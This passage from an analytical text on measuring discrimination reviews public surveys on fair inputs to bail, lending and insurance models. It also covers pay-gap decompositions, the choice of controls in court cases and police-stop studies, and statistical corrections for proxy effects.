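| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

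None of the ten inputs is a protected attribute, but a majority of respondents called five of them unfair. They rated education the least fair, although Johnson and colleagues list it as a legitimate covariate for lending. Respondents in the census-matched sample ranked the inputs in a similar order but agreed less with one another.

To find out why, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also had respondents rate each input on eight properties. Relevance had the largest effect, with each extra point multiplying the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 71 per cent. The odds also rose the more respondents thought that the input could cause a defendant to breach bail (by a factor of 1.29 per point), that it could be assessed reliably (1.27) and that a person could change it by choice (1.18). Respondents were less likely to rate an input fair if it seemed private or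 likely to trap people in a vicious cycle.

The remaining two properties, which concerned discrimination, were whether membership of a protected group could cause the input and whether using the input could harm such groups. Neither had a statistically significant effect. The public's criteria therefore seem closer to the complaint that an address has no bearing of its own on repayment than to the complaint that unequal schools shaped who has a degree. But the model holds relevance constant, so if someone called neighbourhood safety irrelevant because they were worried about race, that worry would show up as an effect of relevance.

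People disagreed most about causes. On a scale where 0 means answers are spread evenly and 1 means everyone agrees, both discrimination properties scored below 0.2 for every input. Yet a single formula predicted about 88 per cent of the fairness ratings from people's ratings of the eight properties. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason similarly but disagree about the facts, so better causal evidence might reduce their disagreement.

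That conclusion may be too hopeful. Respondents were asked whether information was "relevant for making this decision", which is close to asking whether it is fair to use, so the formula may partly be predicting fairness judgments from a reworded version of the same question. Respondents' disagreement about causes also makes it hard to draw a causal graph by consensus.

### A believable link

Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, tested whether people accept any variable that predicts well. A nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults rated 16 kinds of data for car insurance and 16 for lending. Kiviat told them that the company's statistical analysis had found each kind useful for predicting claims or late payments.

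Respondents' approval depended on both the variable and who used it. About three quarters approved of insurers using accident history and of lenders using rent payments, and about as many objected to insurers using grocery purchases and to lenders using race. While 75 per cent thought it fair for insurers to use speeding tickets, only 33 per cent thought it fair for lenders. For credit reports, 68 per cent approved of use by lenders and 36 per cent approved of use by insurers.

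The table shows Kiviat's average ratings for the ten items that appeared in both lists, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair).

| Item | Car insurance | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Credit score | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Income | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Number of past addresses | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Zip code | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Sex | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Social media use | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Race | 1.8 | 1.9 |
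| Websites visited | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Respondents did not find a variable acceptable just because it reflects a person's choices. They rated grocery purchases and website visits about as low as race. They also rated a borrower's college major at 2.1, below zip code, even though a major is a form of education and zip code is the textbook example of a suspect variable.

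In their written explanations, people who called a variable fair usually said that it was related to the outcome. Some cited the company's statistics, but far more gave a reason of their own, such as that someone who pays the television bill on time will probably repay a loan. Others treated the data as a sign of character and argued that a person who is responsible with credit will be a responsible driver. Arguments from character can justify almost any variable, because one can connect nearly any behaviour to being responsible or reckless.

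The most common objection was that a variable grouped together people who deserved different treatment. Half the respondents accepted insurers' use of data on hard braking and sharp turns, but only about 30 per cent accepted data on when people drive. One explained, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." Respondents were split on lenders' use of past addresses, which 36 per cent called fair and 37 per cent unfair, because a move can follow an eviction or a promotion. Many also objected to variables that could reflect events outside a person's control, such as medical bills or rising rents.

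Dutch respondents apply similar criteria. Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, surveyed 999 adults in the Netherlands, a varied but not fully representative sample. On average, respondents rated only two ways of setting a car insurance premium as fairer than neutral: tracking how the customer drives and using the car's maximum speed. They rated charging more for a house number with a letter in it, such as 10A, among the least logical practices. Some Dutch insurers have done this. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) observes that the sense of unfairness provoked by these house-number premiums has nothing to do with ethnicity.

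Perceived logic accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in perceived fairness, and perceived influence over the premium for 54 per cent. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the regressions appear to use one average per respondent and so compare people rather than variables. A respondent who tends to tick "agree" would score high on both measures, whatever they thought of a particular variable such as house number. The ratings of individual practices are better evidence, and they fit the pattern only loosely. For example, respondents saw the price of the car as the most logical basis for a premium but still rated it as unfair.

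### Race and sex when they help the disadvantaged group

Risk scores that ignore sex tend to overstate women's risk of reoffending. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) tested whether people still want risk scores to ignore race or sex after hearing this kind of argument against doing so. Their main sample was 1,009 American adults, representative by sex, age and ethnicity. Half considered a bail tool that could use race, and the other half considered one that could use sex.

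When given no further information, 90 per cent of respondents preferred the race-blind tool and 65 per cent preferred the sex-blind one. These baseline figures come from only 126 people, about 60 for each question.

Another 120 people first read a short argument for using the attribute. In the version about race, they read that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go for the same ones, so three past arrests indicate less danger in a Black defendant than in a white one, and a blind tool would overstate the Black defendant's risk. In the version about sex, they read that women are less violent than men with similar records. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer blind) to 3 (strongly prefer the tool that uses the attribute), the average moved to about zero for both race and sex. The argument left people ambivalent, with no majority for using race. Samples of 209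 computer scientists and 249 lawyers shifted by similar amounts.

In a further test, Nyarko and colleagues gave respondents release figures. The blind tool always released half of each group, while the tool that used race released between 30 and 70 per cent of Black defendants. Support for using race rose with that percentage. Respondents told that using race would release fewer Black defendants answered almost exactly like those given no information, which suggests that many people already assume using race will hurt Black defendants. They seem to favour the blind tool as a way to protect those defendants. Hardly anyone gave this reason in their own words, and most described using race as simply wrong.

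The experiment probably overstates how easily people would change their minds in a public debate. Respondents read only one side of the argument, attributed to experts, and the passage on race ended with the statement that the blind tool "discriminates on the basis of race".

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 598 Americans about a hiring tool and 595 about a bail tool. Each tool came in versions that treated similar people equally, favoured historically marginalised groups, or favoured privileged ones. Respondents of every political leaning and race rated equal treatment at least as highly as any alternative. In hiring, liberals rated the version that favoured marginalised groups about as highly as the equal one, while conservatives considered it as unfair as the version that favoured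 privileged groups. For bail, views of favouring marginalised groups divided by race, with white respondents less favourable than others.

Some of Lima and colleagues' respondents first read two paragraphs about past and present discrimination in hiring or bail, which had no measurable effect on their opinions. This result may differ from Nyarko and colleagues' because an argument about arrests describes a specific error that using race would correct, while a general history of injustice does not. A tool that prefers one of two similarly qualified applicants can also look like it is doing that applicant a favour. If so, people may accept the use of a protected attribute to make a prediction more accurate but not to compensate for past wrongs. No single experiment has compared the two arguments.

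### What respondents do not know

These surveys are good evidence of the reasons people apply and where they agree, but they cannot show whether a variable carries information about a protected group, which depends on the data. In the COMPAS survey, 94 per cent of respondents approved of using a defendant's own criminal history. They had not been told how closely such records track race, or that the same number of arrests might mean different things for Black and white defendants. The passage about arrests made that point, and it changed many people's minds about race.

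Kiviat's respondents likewise knew that each variable predicted claims or late payments, but not whether its use would raise prices for a racial group, though a few raised the possibility themselves. The Dutch survey came closer to testing whether such information matters. One question described a life insurer that charged poorer people more, and explained that people with a migration background would therefore pay more on average. Respondents rated the practice at about 2.0 out of 5. But they also objected when poorer people in general paid more, so the low rating can't be attributed to the information about migration alone.

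Respondents objected to insurers using house numbers because the numbers seemed to have nothing to do with driving. If letters in house numbers mostly mark flats in poorer districts, they could also carry information about income or ethnicity, which respondents would have no way of knowing. An insurer might replace house numbers with a variable that sounds more sensible but carries just as much of that information, and the public would probably approve.

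Most of these surveys also ask whether a rule may use a variable at all, not how much weight the variable should have. A respondent who accepts the use of education may still object to the extra weight it gains when a bank removes group membership from its model. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) proposes a design that could help, in which people say which attributes are morally acceptable and also compare the attributes of two defendants.

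### Majority opinion as a test of legitimacy

Some researchers use approval ratings to choose inputs. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes three versions, which count the people who consider an input fair before they know its effects, those who consider it fair if it makes predictions more accurate, and those who consider it fair even if it increases a disparity between groups. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues found that inputs could be chosen this way with little loss of fairness in outcomes, though some loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

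The best argument for consulting the public is that otherwise institutions often decide for themselves which of their variables are legitimate. The public has to live with the decisions, and its criteria of relevance, reliability and control are reasonable. Surveys can also uncover objections that discrimination law misses, such as the complaint about house numbers.

The share of people who consider a variable fair depends on how the question is put. *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* surveyed 100 Mechanical Turk workers about a bail tool. 26 per cent considered it fair for the tool to use sex, and 55 per cent considered it fair if using sex made the tool more accurate. For race, the figures were 21 and 42 per cent. A majority rule would therefore ban the use of sex on the first question and permit it on the second.

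A majority can also approve a variable that mainly disadvantages a minority, which is what discrimination law exists to prevent. About two thirds of Lima and colleagues' respondents were white, and they disagreed with the other respondents about bail. A majority vote would have made the result depend on the sample's racial make-up. Opinion also changes over time. Kiviat notes that people could once defend paying married men more because they had families to support.

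Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues deny that majority opinion settles whether a practice is fair, even though most of their respondents disliked nearly every practice in the survey. They point out that many people dislike taxes too, and that a practice is not morally fine merely because most people accept it. They also warn that someone who calls a discount unfair in a survey may still buy the cheaper policy.

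It is more defensible to use the surveys to decide who must justify using a variable. If most customers see no connection between a variable and the risk, the insurer could be required to demonstrate one before using it, and a regulator could separately measure what the variable reveals about protected groups. Some insurers might be unable to demonstrate a connection. According to Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, van Bekkum's doctoral research warns of price differences that even the insurer cannot explain.

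## Observational studies of human decisions and the choice of controls

Observational studies of pay, lending, police searches and bail use records of past decisions instead of an experiment. These records can show that one group fared worse than another, but whether that counts as discrimination depends on what the analyst holds constant.

### Splitting a pay gap

In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a way to split the difference in average pay between two groups. The analyst fits one regression of pay on the controls for each group. With a single control X, such as years of education, the gap in average pay Y between white (w) and Black (b) workers is:

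Yw − Yb = (Xw − Xb)·βw + [(αw − αb) + (βw − βb)·Xb]

β is the extra pay that goes with each year of education in a group, and α is the pay the regression predicts for someone with no education. The term before the bracket is the explained gap, which would disappear if both groups had the same education and the same return on it. The bracket is the unexplained gap, which arises because employers pay the two groups differently for the same education.

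Suppose white workers average 14 years of education and earn $10,000 plus $2,000 for each year, while Black workers average 12 years and earn $10,000 plus $1,500 for each year. Average pay is then $38,000 and $28,000. If the analyst values the two-year difference in education at the white workers' rate, it explains 2 × $2,000 = $4,000 of the gap, and the lower return for Black workers leaves 12 × $500 = $6,000 unexplained. If the analyst uses the Black workers' rate instead, education explains only $3,000 and $7,000 remains. As with the Berkeley admissions figures, the result depends on which group is the baseline, and many economists report both versions.

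The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) gives an example from Francine Blau and Andrea Beller, who compared the earnings of white and Black American men 10 to 19 years after they left school. In 1971 the gap was 0.452 on a logarithmic scale, so Black men typically earned about 36 per cent less. The controls explained 0.209 of the gap, including 0.096 for education and 0.061 for working hours, and left 0.243 unexplained. By 1988 the total gap had grown to 0.505, but the unexplained part had shrunk to about 0.17.

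The National Research Council warns against calling the unexplained part "discrimination" and concluding that discrimination fell. The unexplained part also contains the effect of anything relevant that the survey didn't record, such as the quality of a person's schooling. Discrimination can also affect the explained part. Most of the growth in the explained gap between 1971 and 1988 came from differences in hours worked. If employers were offering Black men less work, the regression would have counted some of the discrimination as part of the explained gap.

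### Academic rank in university pay suits

A control is tainted if the discrimination being tested for may have produced it. The standard example is academic rank in pay discrimination suits brought by female professors.

A hypothetical university has 100 men and 100 women with the same education and experience. It pays every professor $100,000 and every lecturer $70,000. Sixty of the men are professors, but only 30 of the women are.

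| Comparison | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | $88,000 | $79,000 | $9,000 |
| Professors only | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Lecturers only | $70,000 | $70,000 | $0 |

Adding rank to the regression removes the whole pay gap, but the pay file would be the same whether promotions were fair or discriminatory. If the promotion committee discriminated against women, controlling for rank hides the discrimination they are complaining about. If the committee promoted people for published research, which the pay file doesn't record, rank stands in for a legitimate factor, and leaving it out makes a fair university appear to discriminate.

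Controlling for rank can mislead even when male and female professors earn the same. If a woman needs a much better publication record than a man to become a professor, the women at that rank are on average stronger than the men, so equal pay underpays them.

American courts have had to decide which side bears the risk of a wrong choice of controls. Rubinfeld, in *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression*, quotes the approach of a federal appeals court in *Ottaviani v. State University of New York* (1989), a suit by female academics. Under that approach, the analyst first lists all the possible "legitimate" factors, by which the court meant nondiscriminatory ones, that are likely to affect pay significantly and could account for the disparity. The plaintiffs can then argue that any remaining difference results from discrimination. The university wanted rank on the list, but the women argued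 that bias had affected rank. The court sided with the university because the women had not proved that its promotions were biased.

Three years earlier, the Supreme Court dealt with missing controls in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service relied on a pay regression that included race, education, length of service and job title. The appeals court rejected it because it left out other factors that could affect pay. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that leaving out a factor normally affects a regression's weight as evidence, not its admissibility. The Court acknowledged that some regressions could be too incomplete to be admissible.

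A plaintiff can therefore go to court without every conceivable control, but the rule provides no test for when a control does more harm than good. In practice, judges have worried more about missing controls than tainted ones. The National Research Council cites Nelson and Bennett's study of 178 federal opinions from 2000 to 2002 that mentioned statistics in employment cases alleging racial discrimination. Plaintiffs lost more than three times as often as they won, and a lack of relevant controls was among the main reasons judges gave for discounting the statistics.

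The better way to settle the argument about rank is to study promotions directly, comparing men and women with similar publications and years of service. If the women are promoted as readily as the men, rank is a reasonable control in the pay study. But publications may depend on who gets laboratory space and lighter teaching loads, so the same argument can arise about controlling for publications.

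### Skills formed before the first job

Derek Neal and William Johnson tried to avoid tainted controls by using one that employers could not have influenced. In *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences* (1996), they followed Americans who had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a test of verbal and mathematical skills, at 18 or younger. About ten years later, Black men earned roughly 22 per cent less than white men of the same age, but only about 7 per cent less than white men with the same test score. Among women, the gap was about 17 per cent, and it disappeared when women with the same score were compared.

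Neal and Johnson concluded that the wage gap mainly reflected a difference in skills, which they traced at least partly to family background and schools. They recommended that research focus on the obstacles Black children face in acquiring skills.

The test score is a much better control than occupation or rank for studying whether employers pay equally skilled people differently. But it is a poor control for measuring the full disadvantage a worker faces because of race, since segregated and underfunded schools lower the score, which is a case of social restriction. Employers' behaviour may also affect the score indirectly, because a teenager who expects employers to ignore her qualifications has less reason to earn them.

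Adding a control can also widen a gap. In *Education and Labor Market Discrimination*, Kevin Lang and Michael Manove (2011) found that Black Americans get more schooling than white Americans with the same test score. When they controlled for both test score and schooling, a substantial wage gap reappeared. Neal and Johnson had deliberately left schooling out. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to different conclusions about how much employers discriminate.

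### Included-variable bias

Leaving out a factor related to both the group and the decision causes omitted-variable bias. Ian Ayres, a professor at Yale Law School, named the opposite error included-variable bias. It arises when an analyst controls for a factor that doesn't justify the decision, and so hides a disparity that the decision causes.

His main example is Duke Power's unjustified diploma requirement in *Griggs*. A regression that controls for diplomas compares Black graduates with white graduates, and Black non-graduates with white non-graduates. It finds little or no racial difference, because the company applied its diploma rule to everyone.

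Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, use a simple model of the case. Only employees with a diploma can be promoted, and their chance of promotion rises with experience from 0 to 100 per cent. If 70 per cent of white employees and 30 per cent of Black employees have a diploma, and experience is distributed the same way in both groups, the company promotes 35 per cent of the white employees and 15 per cent of the Black employees. An analyst who controls only for experience finds this 20-point gap, while one who also controls for the diploma finds no gap.

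The regression that controls for diplomas shows no racial gap, which correctly reflects that the company didn't consult race when it chose whom to promote. That is relevant to a claim of disparate treatment, but it is no defence to a claim of disparate impact, which challenges the diploma rule itself. Even for disparate treatment the control can mislead, because the rule could have been chosen to exclude Black workers. Controlling for neighbourhood would clear a redlining lender in the same way.

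Ayres also re-examined a study of traffic stops by the Los Angeles police. Hutchins, in *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, reports that the original analysis controlled for the officer's age, sex, complaints and commendations, among other things. With those controls, officers were 51 per cent more likely to ask Black people for permission to search than white people, and 4 per cent more likely to ask Hispanic people. Without them, the figures rose to 76 and 16 per cent. (The article seems to print the later search and arrest figures in reverse order. This reading fits its remark that the Hispanic figure grew about fourfold.)

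Whether to control for officers' traits depends on whether the study is judging individual officers or the department. If a police department sends its most complained-about officers to Black districts, Black drivers could face more searches even if each officer treats Black and white drivers alike. Controlling for complaints is reasonable in a study of individual officers, but in a study of the department it would remove the disparity caused by the department's decision about where to send them.

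Many variables are only partly justified as controls, and Ayres proposed capping their coefficients. In his example, car dealers add a larger mark-up to loans for buyers who don't supply full financial documents. Such loans cost more to arrange, but missing documents were associated with an added mark-up of more than three times a reasonable estimate of that cost. If the real cost is $100 and the regression gives missing documents a weight of $300, the analyst fixes the weight at $100. If 50 per cent of minority buyers and 20 per cent of white buyers lack documents, the cap adds 0.30 × $200 = $60 to the racial gap that the dealer has to explain.

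Bornholz and Heckman (2004), in *Measuring Disparate Impacts and Extending Disparate Impact Doctrine to Organ Transplantation*, object that Ayres measures disparity rather than disparate impact as the Supreme Court defined it. They mainly criticize his work on kidney transplants, arguing that if analysts may drop the variables that explain a gap, they will find a gap almost anywhere.

American rules gave priority to patients whose antigens, the markers by which the body recognises foreign tissue, matched those of the donated kidney. White patients matched more often, partly because Black Americans made up 34 per cent of patients with kidney failure but a much smaller share of donors. Ayres argued that anti-rejection drugs had made partial matches much less important and that the fairness claims of Black patients on dialysis outweighed the small benefit of matching. He did not control for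 the degree of matching. Bornholz and Heckman replied that a good match prolongs the life of the kidney and reduces the need for drugs with side effects. They considered a model without matching to have no equivalent of business necessity. They would instead test whether the last Black patient to receive a kidney was as good a match as the last white one.

Their objection is sound against dropping a control merely because it shrinks a gap. It doesn't apply to *Griggs*, where the employer had no evidence that the diploma mattered. Matching is more relevant than a diploma with no bearing on the job, but less so than a medical fact that settles the decision, so it should be neither fully controlled for nor left out. The analyst needs to know how much a match improves the outcome and give it that much weight.

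### Comparing people at equal risk

Risk-adjusted regression does this for every variable at once. The analyst uses all the variables to predict the outcome that the decision-maker is supposed to care about, then controls only for that prediction, so there is no need to sort variables into good and bad controls. An earlier version of the same paper, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues' *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2019), applies the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011.

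American police may stop someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, but may frisk that person (pat down their outer clothing) only if they think the person has a weapon. A frisk is therefore clearly meant to find weapons, and the police record whether they found one.

Jung and colleagues began by estimating risk. They trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to predict whether the officer would find a weapon. The model used everything recorded before the frisk, including race, place, time, the suspected crime and the reason for the stop. They then used it to estimate the risk for everyone police stopped in 2010 and 2011, whether or not an officer frisked them.

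The second step is to compare frisks at equal risk, with a regression of the form:

log-odds of a frisk = θ for the person's group + a function of estimated risk

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Because θ is zero for white pedestrians, a positive θ for Black pedestrians means that officers frisked them more often than they frisked white pedestrians who were equally likely to have a weapon. The table gives the odds relative to those of white pedestrians.

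| What the comparison holds constant | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded facts separately | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The ordinary regression with every control shows only a modest disparity, partly because it treats "furtive movements" as a legitimate explanation for a frisk. Officers recorded this reason more often for some racial groups, but it is a weak predictor of whether someone has a weapon, so the risk model gives it little weight.

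Controlling for risk makes the disparity larger than it is with no controls. By the model's estimates, 2.7 per cent of the white people police stopped had a weapon, compared with 1.5 per cent of the Black people and 1.7 per cent of the Hispanic people. If officers had based frisks on risk, they would have frisked white pedestrians more often. Their actual decisions depended little on risk, since they frisked more than 40 per cent of even the people with the lowest risk.

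Officers may have noticed something that the form doesn't record, such as a nervous answer. The third step checks how much such a fact could matter. Jung and colleagues imagine a hidden yes-or-no factor that could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and they let it have any frequency in each racial group. Even in the worst case, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had higher odds of a frisk than white pedestrians at equal risk.

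They chose the limit of three by experimenting on artificial stops for which they knew the true disparity. When they deleted 20 facts about each stop's circumstances, allowing for a hidden factor of that size was enough for their range to include the true disparity. In the later version of the paper, an analyst instead sets a limit on how far the estimated risks could be from the true ones on average, then finds the largest and smallest disparities consistent with that limit and with the number of weapons police found.

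The headline number covers only people whom police had already stopped, so it doesn't count the harm done by unjustified stops. The method also assumes that finding weapons is the only good reason for a frisk. A police chief might claim that frisking low-risk people deters crime in dangerous districts, which is why the comparison by location matters. Holding location constant reduces the Hispanic disparity somewhat but barely changes the Black one.

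Comparing people at equal risk also does not remove the problem of social restriction. Analysts using this method cannot explain away a disparity with an irrelevant variable, but they can still do so with a relevant one, such as a degree from an unequal school system, whatever its history.

Economists can also avoid choosing controls by using Gary Becker's outcome test, which compares only the results of decisions. If a bank holds minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers it accepts should repay more often than the white ones. But Jung and colleagues show how the test can fail. Suppose white applicants have either a 95 or a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and Black applicants either a 99 or a 50 per cent chance. A bank that lends to everyone above 90 per cent applies the same standard to both groups, yet its Black borrowers repay more often, so the test wrongly indicates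 a double standard. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because the average borrower in a group can be far from the bank's cutoff.

### Bail judges in New York

A judge who sets bail must try to release defendants who will return to court and stay out of trouble. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) therefore compares how often New York City judges released white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. Misconduct potential is what would actually happen if a defendant were released, such as a missed hearing or a new arrest, rather than the risk that a model predicts from the file.

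Researchers can't observe whether a defendant who stays in jail would have committed misconduct if released. Arnold and colleagues address this by relying on the court assigning cases to judges roughly at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. They estimate how many defendants would misbehave if all were released by extending the trend across the most lenient judges, who release nearly everyone, to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

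Suppose, for illustration, that judges who release 80, 85 and 90 per cent of Black defendants see misconduct among 26, 28 and 30 per cent of those they release. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100 per cent gives a misconduct rate of 34 per cent. Out of every 100 Black defendants, the judge who releases 80 therefore frees about 21 of the 34 who would misbehave (61 per cent) and 59 of the 66 who would not (90 per cent). The analyst repeats the calculation for white defendants, compares the Black and white release rates within each of these two groups, and averages the two differences, using the overall misconduct rate as the weight.

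Arnold and colleagues found that judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, 4.2 points of that gap remained (62 per cent, which they round to two thirds). By their most conservative estimate, 87 per cent of the judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

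Controlling for criminal history and type of crime reduced the 4.2-point disparity by 0.7 points. Many earlier studies would have included these controls routinely. Here they would have hidden a sixth of the disparity, because a criminal record can count against Black defendants more than their behaviour after release justifies.

The critics dispute the meaning of "the same". In *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) argue that the bail measure suffers from inframarginality and that a judge can count as discriminatory under it even when using the available information as well as possible.

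A hypothetical judge can sort defendants only into those with a 20 per cent risk of misconduct and those with a 60 per cent risk, and releases only the low-risk ones. In group A, 80 of 100 defendants are low-risk, and in group B 50 of 100 are. The judge applies the same standard to both groups, but releases 89 per cent of the defendants in A who would have behaved well and only 67 per cent of those in B, because a larger share of B's well-behaved defendants have high-risk records. The bail measure would count about 26 points of the 30-point gap in release rates as discrimination, while risk-adjusted regression would count none of it.

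Arnold and colleagues intend their measure to include such cases, because they regard it as disparate impact when someone who would have behaved well stays in jail because people with similar records tend to misbehave. That person has a real grievance, but the judge in the example could avoid it only by having better information or by releasing people who look dangerous on file. The two-thirds figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much prejudice contributes to the gap. To estimate that, they use a separate model of the judges' preferences and skill, and find evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, the use of race as a guide to risk.

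Grossman and colleagues prefer to compare people at equal risk and then look for a better policy. The search for a better policy corresponds to the last stage of a disparate-impact case. They examined about 1.5 million stops by California police in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with a similar estimated risk of carrying contraband. Searching everyone above a fixed level of risk would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps. They offer this as an illustration and say that a court would need to look more closely at how the police work.

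### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

*Systemic Discrimination*, by Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas (2022), defines three terms that clarify several of these disputes. Direct discrimination is a difference in treatment between people who look the same to the decision-maker in every respect except their group. Total discrimination is a difference in treatment between people who are equally qualified, by whatever measure of qualification the analyst adopts. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that is not direct. It arises because equally qualified people reach the decision-maker with different records, often because of someone else's earlier decisions.

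Suppose an employer gives job applicants half a point for each point on a reference from their last manager, and subtracts 2 points from women's scores. Past managers have rated women 10 points lower than equally skilled men.

- Direct discrimination, at equal references: 2 points
- Systemic discrimination, through the references: 0.5 × 10 = 5 points
- Total discrimination, at equal skill: 7 points

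The choice of controls determines which question the analyst answers. Controlling for references measures only the 2 points the employer deducts, while controlling for skill measures all 7. If the employer stopped deducting the 2 points, an audit that compared applicants with identical references would show no gap, but women would still lose 5 points.

This partly resolves the argument about academic rank. A regression that controls for rank tests whether the university pays people of the same rank equally, while one that controls for research output instead tests whether it pays equally productive people equally. Both questions are sensible, but a lawyer should not present the answer to one as the answer to the other. In New York, about 3.5 of the 4.2 points remained after Arnold and colleagues controlled for criminal history and type of crime. Those 3.5 points can't all be called direct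 discrimination, because judges also see facts that are missing from the data.

The terms don't define what counts as a qualification. An analyst who thinks that unjust schools shaped people's skills can start the comparison earlier, for example with children of the same age, but will then measure the combined conduct of many institutions.

### Party as a control in voting cases

The Supreme Court addressed a similar choice in *Louisiana v. Callais* on 29 April 2026. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids states to dilute the votes of racial minorities, for example by drawing districts in which white voters always outvote them. Louisiana had created a second district with a Black majority after a court ordered it to redraw its map. A lower court found that the legislature had used race to join Black neighbourhoods from Baton Rouge to Shreveport in a slash-shaped district. The Congressional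 Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* gives the district's length as 250 miles. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) reported that the justices held, six to three, that the map was itself an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

The Court also changed the evidence that challengers will need. Under the test it had used since *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), challengers had to show that minority voters could form a majority in a compact district, that minority voters voted as a bloc, and that white voters usually voted as a bloc to defeat the candidates minority voters preferred. The League of Women Voters' *Louisiana v. Callais* gives figures from an earlier Alabama case, in which more than 90 per cent of Black voters and less than 20 per cent of white voters supported the candidates Black voters preferred.

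Such figures are no longer enough. According to JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026), challengers must now control for party affiliation when they analyse voting by race. They must also draw their alternative maps without using race, while still meeting the state's partisan aims, such as protecting incumbents. Party thus counts as a legitimate factor both in explaining how people vote and in drawing districts.

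If 90 per cent of Black voters and 20 per cent of white voters are Democrats, the rest are Republicans, and everyone votes for their own party, support for Democrats differs by 70 points between the two groups. Controlling for party reduces the difference to zero, because Black and white voters within each party vote the same way.

The argument for controlling for party is that losing an election because one's party is unpopular isn't racial discrimination, since white Democrats in the same district lose too. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* adds the Court's constitutional reason. Congress passed the Act to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which the Court reads as a ban on intentional racial discrimination, and the Court's new reading of the Act keeps it within that limit.

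But party may be as tainted a control here as rank is in a pay suit. If racial issues led Black and white voters to choose different parties, party lies on the path from race to the vote, and holding it constant removes much of the racial division the Act was meant to address. A legislature can also use race as a proxy for party, splitting up Black neighbourhoods to weaken Democrats. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the ruling leaves Section 2 "all but a dead letter", according to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*.

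The National Research Council warns that regressions become unreliable when two groups hardly overlap on a control. Where very few Black voters are Republicans, for example, a comparison of Black and white Republicans relies on very few Black voters. Primary elections partly solve this problem because all the candidates belong to one party, so a racial split in the vote can't reflect a preference for one party over the other. But primary results don't show whether white voters would desert their party's Black nominee in the general election.

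## Correction methods tested on bail, unemployment and inspection data

An agency that scores people can try to correct the score for proxy effects before using it. The simplest correction is to delete suspect variables. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes this as a popular approach and notes that policymakers may expect it of anyone who builds a decision model. But deletion discards useful information, so economists have tried methods that keep the variables but adjust them or their weights.

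### Profiling unemployed workers

Under the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services programme, American states try to predict which newly unemployed people will use up their benefits, so they can offer them early help finding work. Pope and Sydnor (2011) use data from the programme to illustrate a correction method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. They sort predictors into socially acceptable ones, contentious ones such as zip codes and credit scores, and socially unacceptable ones such as race, sex and age. These groups roughly match Johnson and colleagues' legitimate, suspect and protected variables.

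The state fits a model with all the predictors, then predicts each claimant's risk using average values for race, sex and age instead of the claimant's own. Suppose living in a certain zip code adds 9 points to the predicted risk when the model leaves out race, but only 6 when race is included. The correction removes the 3 points attributable to race and keeps the other 6, whereas a ban on zip codes would remove all 9.

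Pope and Sydnor report that their method can eliminate proxy effects while keeping predictive accuracy that a ban on contentious variables would lose. A ban is a weak benchmark, and it doesn't remove the proxy effects, because the remaining variables can still absorb part of race's weight. The bail studies below provide a harder comparison, with a model that uses every variable, including race.

Once a state applies the correction, it handles acceptable and contentious variables in the same way, so the line between them does not affect the scores. Only the line separating race, sex and age from the other variables does.

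### Restaurants with few counterparts

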